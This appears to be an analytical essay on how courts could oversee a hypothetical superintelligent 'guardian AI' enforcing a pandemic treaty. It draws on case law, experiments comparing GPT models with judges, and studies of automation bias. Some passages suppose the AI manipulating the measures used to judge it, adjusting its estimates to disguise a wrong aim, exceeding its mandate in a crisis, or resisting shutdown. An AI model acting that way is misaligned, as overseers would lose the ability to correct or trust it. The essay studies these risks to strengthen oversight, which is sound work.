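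States would have a much better claim to choose the means of complying. Suppose the treaty forbids any research with more than a 1 in 200 chance of causing a pandemic. If new filters and stricter training cut the chance of an escape from 10% to 2%, the overall risk would fall from 1 in 50 to 1 in 250 by the AI's own figures. The state could keep the laboratory open and still obey the treaty. The AI could object that the filters would not work so well, but it would have to defend that claim about a particular building, which engineers could inspect.

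Some of the Court's language stresses expertise. In *Hatton* it quoted an earlier judgment's description of aircraft noise as a "difficult social and technical sphere", and in the Swiss case it said that the complexity of environmental policy makes its own role mainly subsidiary. On this reading, judges leave states room because the subject is hard, so a decision-maker that found it easy would deserve even more.

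This reading does not fit the results very well. Climate change is about as complex as any subject the Court has faced, yet the Court narrowed the state's margin of appreciation in setting aims. The strong expert evidence came from the IPCC rather than the Swiss government, and the judges used it against the government. Difficulty seems to matter mostly because it adds to the case for leaving a contested policy to people with a mandate.

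That result should also worry states that hope the margin would protect them from a guardian AI. A tribunal could treat the AI the way the judges treated the IPCC, as the source of the science that limits what a state may choose. The comparison is loose, because the IPCC's reports draw on thousands of scientists who criticise one another's work, and Switzerland accepted the basic findings. The 2-in-100 estimate comes from a single system, and the laboratory's scientists reject it. But judges might overlook these differences after 20 years of the AI's accurate forecasts.

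### The microscope and the merger

European Union courts have a doctrine much better suited to reviewing a guardian AI. When the European Commission makes a complex technical or economic assessment, the courts generally set it aside only for a manifest error, a misuse of power, or a fault in the facts, reasons or procedure. They openly justify this restraint by the complexity of the subject. Two of their judgments show how much a court can still do under this rule.

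*Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte*, decided by the European Court of Justice in 1991, began when the university imported an electron microscope from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty unless a European manufacturer made an equivalent, and the Commission decided that one did. The Commission had asked a group of experts, whose advice it always followed because it had no other source of information.

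The judges accepted that the Commission needed some latitude on technical questions, but reasoned that this made fair procedure more important, because procedure was most of what a court could still enforce. The Commission had to examine the case carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons, and it had failed on all three. Nothing showed that the experts knew the sciences for which the university wanted the microscope, and the university had never had a chance to explain its needs to them. The judges struck down the decision without comparing the two microscopes.

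Asking whether the advisers were competent would be of little use in reviewing a superintelligence. The duty to hear the other side would be more useful, because even a perfect expert on microscopes would have had to ask the university what it planned to do with the instrument.

The second judgment, the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), concerned a prediction about a merger. Tetra Laval, whose subsidiary Tetra Pak dominated the market for drinks cartons, wanted to buy Sidel, which made machines for producing plastic bottles. The Commission blocked the deal because it expected plastic bottles to become a serious rival to cartons and feared that the merged company would use its strength in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines. The EU's lower court annulled the decision, and the Court of Justice upheld that result.

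It said that judges must respect the Commission's discretion in economic matters but must still examine its evidence, and listed what they should check. The table applies the list to the laboratory's case.

| What the judges check about the evidence | In the laboratory's case | Can they do it without matching the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Is it accurate? | Does the laboratory hold the viruses that the estimate assumes? | Yes, by looking in the freezers |
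| Is it reliable? | Do the accident records come from laboratories that report honestly? | Mostly |
| Is it consistent? | Did the AI assume the same chance of escape for similar laboratories? | Yes, if it discloses its other estimates |
| Is it complete? | Did the AI take the new filters into account? | Partly, if the laboratory points out what is missing |
| Can it support the conclusion? | Does all this add up to 2 in 100? | Probably not |

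The Commission's case had failed on several of these points. For example, the Commission predicted strong growth in plastic bottles for long-life milk, but only one of the three outside reports it cited dealt with the subject, and that report forecast very little growth. The judges could discover this by reading the reports.

The Court of Justice also said that a prediction needs especially careful review, because cause and effect are hard to trace and a weak step in the reasoning is easy to miss. American judges have tended to do the opposite and defer most on predictions. The European approach seems better for the guardian AI, whose most important orders would all rest on predictions. But it helps only with the parts of a prediction that judges can follow, and the laboratory's case depends on the last row of the table.

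Quack, Ehlermann and colleagues concluded in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* that the lower court would in practice remain the final judge of disputes about the Commission's evidence. That court had advantages the tribunal would lack. Tetra Laval could hire economists as good as the Commission's, so someone in the courtroom could follow every step of the Commission's argument and had good reason to attack it.

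### Hormones, a paper mill and whales

International courts and tribunals have faced the same difficulty with less settled rules. The European Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones and lost a case about the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 1998. It then produced a new risk assessment and argued that the United States and Canada should lift their retaliatory tariffs. A WTO panel consulted scientists, found the critics of the new assessment more convincing, and ruled that the assessment did not justify the ban.

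In *Continued Suspension* (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body held that the panel had wrongly carried out its own risk assessment instead of reviewing the existing one. A panel should identify the science behind a measure, which can be a minority view, and check that it comes from a qualified and respected source and meets normal scientific standards. It should then ask whether the reasoning is coherent and whether the results support the measure.

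Judges who are not scientists can apply this test, because they need to know only whether a view is respectable. But in the laboratory's case both estimates might pass. If the tribunal is reviewing the guardian AI's order, the AI's estimate of 2 in 100 would be good enough and the order would stand. If it is reviewing the state's decision to permit the research, the laboratory's estimate of 1 in 10,000 would be good enough and the research would continue. The outcome would then depend on whose decision the treaty puts under review, so its drafters should choose carefully.

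The Appellate Body also faulted the panel's choice of advisers, because two of them had worked on the international studies that the Europeans were disputing and were in effect judging their own work. A tribunal that asked a copy of the guardian AI for technical advice would have the same problem. The Appellate Body could not decide whether the ban was lawful, and the Europeans settled with the United States in 2009 and with Canada in 2011.

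In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, largely did without experts of its own. Uruguay had let a Finnish company build a large pulp mill on the river that forms its border with Argentina. The judges found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the mill without first informing the two countries' joint river commission. They could establish this from the dates on documents. They also found, by 11 votes to 3, that Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully.

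The second question was far harder. Both countries filed enormous scientific reports that contradicted each other, and the scientists who wrote them addressed the court as members of the legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them. Argentina blamed the mill for a bloom of algae in February 2009. The judges weighed the reports themselves and held that Argentina had not established the link.

Judges Awn Al-Khasawneh and Bruno Simma dissented because of this method. They argued that the court could not properly weigh such complex evidence alone and should have appointed experts or made the parties' scientists testify as witnesses. They also criticised the practice of consulting scientists privately, because the parties cannot answer what those scientists say. Their criticism seems right to me. When judges cannot follow the evidence, the party with the burden of proof tends to lose, and a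 court that presents this as a finding about the river misleads readers about why that party lost.

The court did better four years later in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), where scientists for both sides gave evidence and answered questions from the opposing lawyers. A treaty bans commercial whaling but lets states permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception, and Australia argued that the research was a cover for selling meat.

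The judges asked whether the programme's design and operation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims, and declined to say whether it was good science. Japan had planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as under its previous programme, along with 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. It killed no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons, and in one season just 103 minkes. Yet it kept the same aims and targets and maintained that the research was going well, which made it hard to see why the programme needed 850 minkes if 103 were enough for useful results.

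Other evidence also counted against Japan. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales since 2005, but it could name only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme, and those used data from nine whales. It offered little evidence that it had seriously considered non-lethal methods. Its own expert witness said that Japanese scientists had not always explained clearly how they chose their sample sizes. The court ruled against Japan by 12 votes to 4.

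Almost everything in that judgment is arithmetic or careful reading, and the same method might help a tribunal that doubted a guardian AI's aims. Suppose the AI says that it decides which research to stop by how risky the research is. If it closes a laboratory with a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a pandemic and spares one with a 1-in-50 chance, its stated aim does not explain its orders. The judges could notice this across many cases even if they could not check any of the estimates. But they would be relying on the AI's own figures. Unlike Japan, which could not hide how many whales it had killed, a system with a wrong aim might adjust its estimates until every order fitted its stated aim.

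### The bank that answered in a month

The European Central Bank (ECB) may be the closest existing counterpart to a guardian AI. It has great expertise and power over whole economies, and governments may not give it instructions. From 2015 it bought more than €2 trillion of bonds, mostly government bonds, to raise inflation, which was too low. A group of Germans complained that this went beyond monetary policy, the only kind of policy the bank may conduct. In 2018 the European Court of Justice found no manifest error and upheld the programme, stressing how technical the bank's forecasts and choices were.

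On 5 May 2020 the German Constitutional Court refused to accept that ruling, by 7 votes to 1. It called the European judges' review incomprehensible and declared, for the first time, that EU institutions had exceeded their powers. It objected that the bank had not shown how it weighed its inflation target against the programme's effects on savers, pensions, house prices, government debt and failing companies that cheap credit kept alive. If the bank did not supply this assessment within three months, Germany's central bank would have to stop taking part in the programme.

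The German judges could see, without working out the right balance themselves, that the bank's published decisions contained no such weighing. Many economists still thought the judges had misunderstood the subject, because monetary policy works through its effects on saving and borrowing, so a court cannot neatly separate the policy from those effects. A tribunal that demanded explanations from a superintelligence could easily ask for a distinction that made equally little sense.

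The bank's governing council discussed the programme's benefits and side effects in early June and published an account of the discussion later that month. The bank also let the German government and parliament read internal documents, some of them confidential. In July the parliament declared itself satisfied. In April 2021 the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt to enforce its judgment further. The European Commission began proceedings against Germany for defying the Court of Justice, and dropped them that December after the German government formally accepted that EU law takes priority.

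The purchases never stopped, and nothing suggests that the bank would have acted differently if it had done the weighing earlier. The public did get a clearer account of who paid for the policy. A guardian AI could give the tribunal the same kind of document in seconds, and judges would find it just as hard to tell whether the reasons in it had influenced the decision.

The two courts also disagreed about how the bank's independence should affect review. The European judges gave the bank wide discretion because of its expertise. The German judges argued that an institution so far removed from voters must keep strictly to its mandate, and that courts must check that it does. The same reasoning underlies the margin of appreciation, which leaves national authorities more room partly because they answer to voters.

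National courts, as well as the treaty's own tribunal, could make a strong argument for reviewing a guardian AI closely. A constitutional court might declare an order unlawful after the tribunal had upheld it. Even a system that obeyed every court could not obey both if one required it to enforce the order and the other forbade it, so the treaty would have to specify which ruling prevails.

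## If the machine reads the law better, why should judges have the last word?

Whichever court prevails, the treaty would give human judges the last word on its meaning. The usual defence is that law is the judges' own field, as the US Supreme Court said when it ended Chevron deference. But a guardian AI might be better than the judges at law as well as virology. Experiments on much weaker systems give some reason to expect this, though they also show how hard it is to define "better".

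### A war-crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges and 91 law students had already decided in experiments by the legal scholars Spamann and Klöhn. The case came from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, where a trial court had convicted a high-ranking officer of aiding war crimes by supporting an army that committed them. The appeal depended on whether prosecutors had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

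Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants received an earlier ruling that prosecutors need not prove this, which supported the conviction, while others received a ruling that prosecutors must prove it, which supported reversal. The defendant was either a remorseful man who later worked for reconciliation or an unrepentant one who ridiculed the tribunal, which should not matter legally. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, calculated from the published differences.

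| Who decided | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal | Remorseful defendant | Unrepentant defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

GPT-4o and the students tended to follow the precedent and largely ignored the defendant's character. The judges upheld the conviction more often when the precedent weighed against it, and they were much harder on the unrepentant defendant. No judge mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three judges gave reasons that supported the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did.

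Posner and Saran say that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly. That is generous, since it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions it should have reversed under the precedent. It was also given only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent, because the full texts were too long for it. The judges had only an hour, and only 31 of them were split among four versions of the case, so a few votes could change their percentages a lot.

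No answer in this experiment was strictly correct, because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding and a judge could lawfully reject it. Posner and Saran therefore say there is no objective standard for deciding whether the model or the judges did better. Legal formalists, who want judges to apply rules and precedents whatever the consequences, would prefer GPT-4o. Legal realists think judges depart from the rules to avoid bad results, and many think they sometimes should, so they might prefer the judges.

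Despite this, Posner and Saran lean towards the judges. They argue that GPT-4o decided like the students, and that nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. But students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring whether a defendant is likeable. It was also hard to make the model less formalist. When Posner and Saran told it to decide as a legal realist, it still upheld the remorseful man's conviction every time, and used policy arguments to defend the existing rule.

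### Kansas or Nebraska

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, tested a newer model, GPT-5, on a more ordinary problem that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 federal judges. A woman is badly injured in a car her friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

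A judge in Wyoming must follow a firm rule and apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while a judge in South Dakota has a looser standard and must work out which state has the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where both friends lived, which was never the state where they crashed. They also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

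GPT-5 gave the designers' answer in all 200 runs, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Sympathy had no clear effect on either. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap, since only 31% applied Kansas law, although the designers' answer called for it in 46% of their cases.

The designers fixed the "correct" answers in advance, and Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard permits only one. One judge chose Kansas law because the friends had rented the car, crashed and received treatment there, which is a respectable argument. Wyoming gives a fairer comparison because its rule leaves no room for such arguments. If the four Wyoming versions count equally, the judges followed the law about 77% of the time there, compared with 45% in South Dakota. They still got a clear rule wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, though they had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

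An older model, GPT-4.1, chose the law of the friends' home state every time, so it got a perfect score in South Dakota and zero in Wyoming. Human judges who misread a rule tend to misread it in different ways, so a colleague may notice. A guardian AI that misunderstood one word of its treaty might misunderstand it in all 10,000 orders. This is a reason to have somebody else check its readings, even if it makes fewer mistakes than the judges would.

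The difference between the two states also matters for the treaty. If the treaty defines "research", whether the word covers computer simulations may be a question like Wyoming's, which a better reader will answer more reliably. "Serious risk" is more like South Dakota's standard. When several answers fit the words equally well, reading skill can't decide between them, and whoever answers is making a choice. Judges therefore have the strongest claim to the last word where the law doesn't determine the answer. This is almost the reverse of the Supreme Court's argument, which relied on judges' skill at finding the single best reading.

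Posner seems to have something similar in mind for close cases. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he said he wanted a human to "flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Judging a judge by the opinions

In *Chief Justice Robots*, law professor Volokh (2019) argues that if a program writes good enough judicial opinions, it should not matter how it produces them. To test whether they are good enough, he would have the program and perhaps ten human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read them without knowing which ones the program wrote. The program would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human's did.

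Volokh uses persuasion as the test because experts disagree about which legal answers are correct, and a reader persuaded by an opinion already believes its answer is right. A program that passed could start by drafting opinions for human judges and later be promoted to judge. Similarly, law firm partners check every brief a junior lawyer writes at first, but eventually they make one overall assessment of the lawyer and stop checking. Volokh accepts that AI judges would probably require changes to American constitutions.

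For the guardian AI, this would mean testing its readings of the treaty thoroughly and then giving up case-by-case review. But persuasion is a sign of quality only if the panel can tell a sound argument from one that merely sounds convincing. Volokh trusts retired judges to do this because they have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. Those advocates were all human, though, and a superintelligence might be able to persuade the panel of almost any reading.

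Volokh proposes a better test for findings of fact, in which the organisers know the truth and the contestants do not. The tribunal could run this test on the contents of freezers, but not on the 2-in-100 estimate.

Volokh's AI judge is also neutral, whereas the guardian AI would be a party to the case. When the guardian AI decides what "serious risk" means, it sets the limits of its own power. So even if Volokh is right, his argument supports replacing the tribunal with a separate AI judge, not letting the guardian AI rule on its own orders.

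Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) replies to Volokh in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that good opinions are not enough, because a judge's stated reasons must be the ones on which the judge decided. He imagines a "syntax monster" that studies patterns in existing texts and predicts, word for word, what a human judge would write. In his example, it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the true answer is about patterns of letters, which gives him no reason to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks that any AI that works by finding correlations has this defect, however accurate it is. A human judge could fix this by deciding each case afresh, but then the AI's ruling would be unnecessary. In practice, he warns, overworked judges would be tempted to simply approve what the AI had written.

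The argument depends on his assumption that future AI will still decide only by correlation. He does not deny that computers can engage in moral reasoning, but he holds that a system that decides this way could not base its decisions on the sort of reasons Tom is asking for. Human judges do not always meet this standard either. In the war-crimes experiment, they wrote about statutes and precedents and never mentioned the sympathy that seems to have swayed them. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that we only suspect human judges of falling short but know that machines do, though the experiment makes that suspicion fairly strong.

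### Judges who are unsure what is right

Even honest judges may be unable to explain their decisions in the way people want machines to. Cox (2026) says in *Hardwiring Hercules?* that people who demand explanations usually want the stated justification to match the reasons that produced the decision. But judges are sometimes unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts, and Cox argues that a judge who responds rationally to this uncertainty will often not give a justification that matches those reasons.

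Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the treaty's values favour stopping the laboratory's research, and a 40% chance that stopping it would gravely violate the scientists' rights. If violating those rights would be much worse than wrongly letting the research continue, the judge might sensibly rule for the laboratory. In the written opinion, the judge would probably defend the scientists' rights with full confidence and leave out the weighing of risks that decided the case.

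Cox thinks the same uncertainty weakens the case for machines. Nobody can say that an AI makes better decisions without knowing what "better" means. Designers who do not know may pick an objective and build it in without allowing for how bad the results would be if they picked wrongly. For Cox, the important question is whether to settle such matters once for many cases or one case at a time. A self-driving car has no time to deliberate in a crash, so its designers must settle them in advance. In court, working through the hard cases may be the purpose of the process.

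A guardian AI might set the value of early vaccines once and apply it to every order, while a tribunal could revise that value as it learned from each appeal. The tribunal may not keep this advantage. Cox notes that engineers are already working on systems that remain uncertain about their own objectives, and such a system could also revise its view case by case.

### Knowing best and being in charge

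Even an AI that decided better by every measure might have no right to decide. Rost collects the main philosophical arguments about this. The most favorable to the AI is Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, in which an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people act on reasons they already have. A state already has good reason to prevent pandemics. On this view, it should obey the guardian AI if that would prevent them better than following its own judgment, even if it cannot understand the AI's reasoning.

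But Raz limits this to cases where people can assess the authority's record for themselves. Rost sees two obstacles to doing so with a superintelligence. Its interventions change events so much that nobody can say what would have happened without them, and it could foresee and influence the measures people use to judge it. A record of reading treaties would be harder still to assess, because no later event would show who understood "serious" correctly.

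A simpler defence is that political institutions are legitimate to the extent that they produce just outcomes. Rost considers this the strongest case for AI governance, but it also requires an independent way to evaluate outcomes and notice failures. Someone must check that the chosen measures capture what people value, and if only the AI can do that, it is evaluating its own performance. So the two theories most favourable to the AI's authority both depend on someone outside it being able to judge how well it is doing.

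David Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". Your dentist knows more about your teeth than you do, but cannot force you to have one removed. Likewise, the guardian AI could advise the tribunal on the law without having the right to make the final decision.

Estlund's point applies to judges too, since their skill at law does not by itself entitle them to the last word. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was infallible only because it was final. Disputes have to end somewhere, and a court can end them without being right more often than anyone else. But disputes would also end if the AI had the last word, so the need for finality is not a reason to prefer judges.

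Philip Pettit's theory gives a reason to choose judges. For Pettit, people are not free if anyone has the *power* to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a perfectly kind superintelligence would still dominate people unless they had effective control over it. Under the theory of public reason, associated with John Rawls, those in power must be able to justify how they use it in terms that all reasonable citizens could assess and accept. Jürgen Habermas thinks that law must also come from discussion among free and equal citizens, and a guardian AI is not one of those citizens.

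Under these theories, a human court's last word has value regardless of its accuracy. But Pettit requires real control, and judges who cannot tell when an order is arbitrary can give the laboratory a hearing but little control.

### Six conditions and how they fail

Rost combines these ideas with others into six conditions for giving an AI a role in government. A proposal that fails any one of them is inadequate. Rost applies the conditions to a limited superintelligent authority that at least tries to carry out its mandate.

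| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong | Can it be fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the justification for its power | They cannot follow its reasoning | Only with new political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can inspect it, question it and impose penalties | They cannot evaluate its answers | Perhaps, with technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Humans can correct it or shut it down | Nobody knows how to guarantee this in a system able to resist | Perhaps, with technical progress |
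| Non-domination | People can effectively contest its decisions | Its superior ability gives it power they cannot control | Only with new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | It outperforms them at nearly everything | Perhaps, with better institutions |
| Resilience | Its failures stay contained | Too much depends on a single system | Perhaps, with better institutions |

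Rost calls four of these failures structural, meaning that they come from the gap in ability and would appear however people built the system. They are the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience.

Better institutions might fix the problems with subsidiarity and resilience. The danger with subsidiarity is that the AI's role keeps growing. Parliaments might see how well it works and give it one new task after another, each by a proper vote. Or it might exceed its mandate in a crisis and win approval afterwards because it succeeded. A court that enforced clear limits could slow this growth. For resilience, Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another.

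Rost does not think better institutions can fix the failures of legitimacy and non-domination. The usual remedy for a body that dominates people is to narrow its mandate or replace its officials, but that does not help much if the domination comes from the difference in ability itself.

Some of the checks would also fail together. One working check can make up for a weak one. A central bank can be secretive about its reasoning, for example, but legislators can still question its leaders and replace them. With a superintelligence, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would all depend on whether humans can assess what it does, so losing that ability would damage all three. In the laboratory's case, a tribunal, a parliamentary committee and a duty to give reasons may therefore provide much less protection than three separate safeguards should. If nobody involved can assess the 2-in-100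 estimate, a bad estimate will probably get past them all.

A critic could object that the result is rigged, because Rost takes the conditions from democratic theory, which expects citizens to understand their rulers, and applies them to a system whose abilities exceed every human's. Rost replies that the same conditions give varied results for existing institutions. The Roman dictator, for example, did fairly well on corrigibility. Cincinnatus resigned in 458 BC, sixteen days into a term that could have lasted six months, though later emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies. The varied results show that the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but they only partly answer the objection, because none of those institutions was beyond human understanding.

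### How much has to be incomprehensible?

Some of these failures would occur even if people could follow a superintelligence's reasoning, which Rost expects they won't be able to do. If one perfectly transparent system did all the world's pandemic prevention, a fault in it would still leave everyone exposed. The AI's mandate could also keep growing just because it did everything better than anyone else, even if people understood how it did so.

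The failure of legitimacy does depend on incomprehensibility, but Rost assumes too quickly that people cannot assess a justification if they cannot follow the reasoning that produced it. An AI that found a conflict between two clauses of the treaty could quote them, just as it could point to a cracked filter in the laboratory. Public reason requires a justification that people can assess, even if they don't understand how anyone thought of it. Law is well suited to this because legal arguments refer to texts that judges can read. The judges would still find it hard to know whether the AI had left out a better argument for the other side.

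The treaty's drafters could take advantage of this by making an order binding only if the tribunal can follow the case for it. This would not restrict how the AI thinks. But the AI would have to leave alone some dangers it had correctly identified, perhaps including the laboratory, if it could support the order only with its own estimate.

Non-domination also looks less hopeless if the AI obeys the tribunal, because the judges then have formal control over it and only need to know when to use that control. They can tell when the AI has denied someone a hearing or acted outside a clearly defined mandate. The three linked checks can all work on questions like these, but all three may fail on the 2-in-100 estimate. So whether they fail together depends on the question, even with the same system and the same judges.

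Rost suggests limiting a superintelligent authority to areas where people can judge it by its results. That would exclude much of what a guardian AI is for, because people can't tell a pandemic it prevented from one that was never going to happen. Rost's worry about the checks therefore still applies to the 2-in-100 estimate, even if the judges can follow everything else in the order.

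## What happens when less accurate people can overrule a more accurate system?

Nobody may ever learn who was right about the laboratory, but researchers have studied tasks where the right answer can be known, such as spotting fake reviews, diagnosing patients and predicting which defendants will reoffend. In most of these studies, a person sees a system's answer and then makes the final decision, roughly as a judge does when reviewing an order.

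### Worse together than the machine alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI performed separately and together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners alone. This loss is small, and a little of it may be an artefact, because picking the better partner after seeing the results favours whichever one scored higher by chance.

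The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on the people's results by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54 standard deviations. One team used the same design and the same quality of AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, people scored 81%, and the two together scored 90%.

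Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, the tribunal would be worst at judging when to intervene on the questions where the guardian AI's advantage was largest.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since built a system of AI agents that finds new experiments, reads them and updates the totals. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the system had covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error on this loss and the earlier one of 0.23 overlap, so the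 loss has not clearly grown, but better models have not removed it. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so individual figures may be wrong, though such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the earlier pattern.

### Doctors with current models

AI is already much more accurate than people on some tasks. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and names the disease. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 304 very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80% against 47%. The doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally pass the hardest cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System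 Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study was a simulation and did not establish what would happen to real patients.

Microsoft also did not test doctors as reviewers of the system's answers, but the scores suggest what would happen if doctors overruled it whenever they disagreed. If the two made mistakes independently, the doctor would be right in about 10% of the hard cases where they disagreed and one of them was right. The true figure would probably be lower, because doctors are likely to get the same cases wrong as the system.

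*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. But doctors using the AI still didn't clearly beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026).

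Doctors who can overrule a more accurate AI can do worse than AI alone, partly because they leave good advice unused. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, asked 101 American generalists to write treatment plans for cases that would usually go to a specialist. Doctors who could consult GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than doctors without AI, but scored below leading models alone. The doctors with AI averaged fewer than two exchanges with the model and omitted many of its sound suggestions. If they had added all its suggestions to their plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the doctors' own plans or the model's, so the doctors must have thought of useful things that the model missed.

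A treatment plan is a list that two parties can each add to, whereas the tribunal mostly has to uphold an order or set it aside. The tribunal could get some of the same benefit when it chooses a remedy, for instance by adding the laboratory's proposal for new filters to the AI's list of precautions.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes data on how well doctors choose when to overrule an AI system. Forty-six doctors in dermatology each answered 16 questions. They then saw the system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But the published counts imply that the system alone, which ran on a fairly weak model, was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have been more accurate overall if they had copied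 every answer.

In 92 cases, a doctor held out against the system when one of the two was right. Overruling the system does more good than harm only if the doctor is right more than half the time, and the doctor was right in only 31 of these cases (34%). Doctors did better when they had a specific objection. They were right in 23 of 56 cases (41%) when they held out because none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, compared with 8 of 36 (22%) when a source did seem to support it. Checking the evidence for an answer is a narrower test than asking whether you agree with it, and here it nearly doubled the success rate.

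| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosis (2024 trial) | 74% | about 90% | 76% |
| Dermatology questions | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |

### Approving everything

A reviewer can fail by accepting whatever the machine recommends, even against their own evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced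 radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

These radiologists could read mammograms well, but ten correct answers were enough to make many of them stop trusting what they saw. A guardian AI might issue thousands of correct orders before the tribunal reviewed its first bad one.

Evidence that seems to support a system's wrong answer can make people more likely to give up a right one. In the dermatology study, some doctors began with the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the system. When none of the system's sources seemed to support its answer, 23 of 25 doctors kept their own. When a source did seem to support it, only 8 of 23 did. The numbers are small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A superintelligence could probably find a respectable source to support almost any order, so checking for a supporting source, which helped some of these doctors, could mislead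 the tribunal.

Judges may also have selfish reasons to go along with a machine. The economist Albright studied bail decisions where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, explains that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even though the predictions behind them had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendant. Albright thinks the recommendations let judges share the blame for mistakes. The tribunal's judges would face a more extreme version of this incentive. If they set aside an order to close a laboratory and a pandemic followed, everyone would know they were at fault, whereas few people would ever find out if they upheld an order to close a safe one.

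Public pressure doesn't seem to make judges use algorithmic advice better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote. Misconduct by defendants barely changed.

### Overruling at random

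Bail judges more often make the opposite mistake. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judges were legally required to consider only whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. A simple scoring tool predicted this and recommended release or detention. The judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

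Checking whether the judges were right posed a problem much like the laboratory's, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone in a given risk group, so their cases show roughly how the whole group would behave. The researchers could then compare each judge with what the tool would have achieved by releasing the same number of people. This way, leniency or strictness alone did not count as a mistake.

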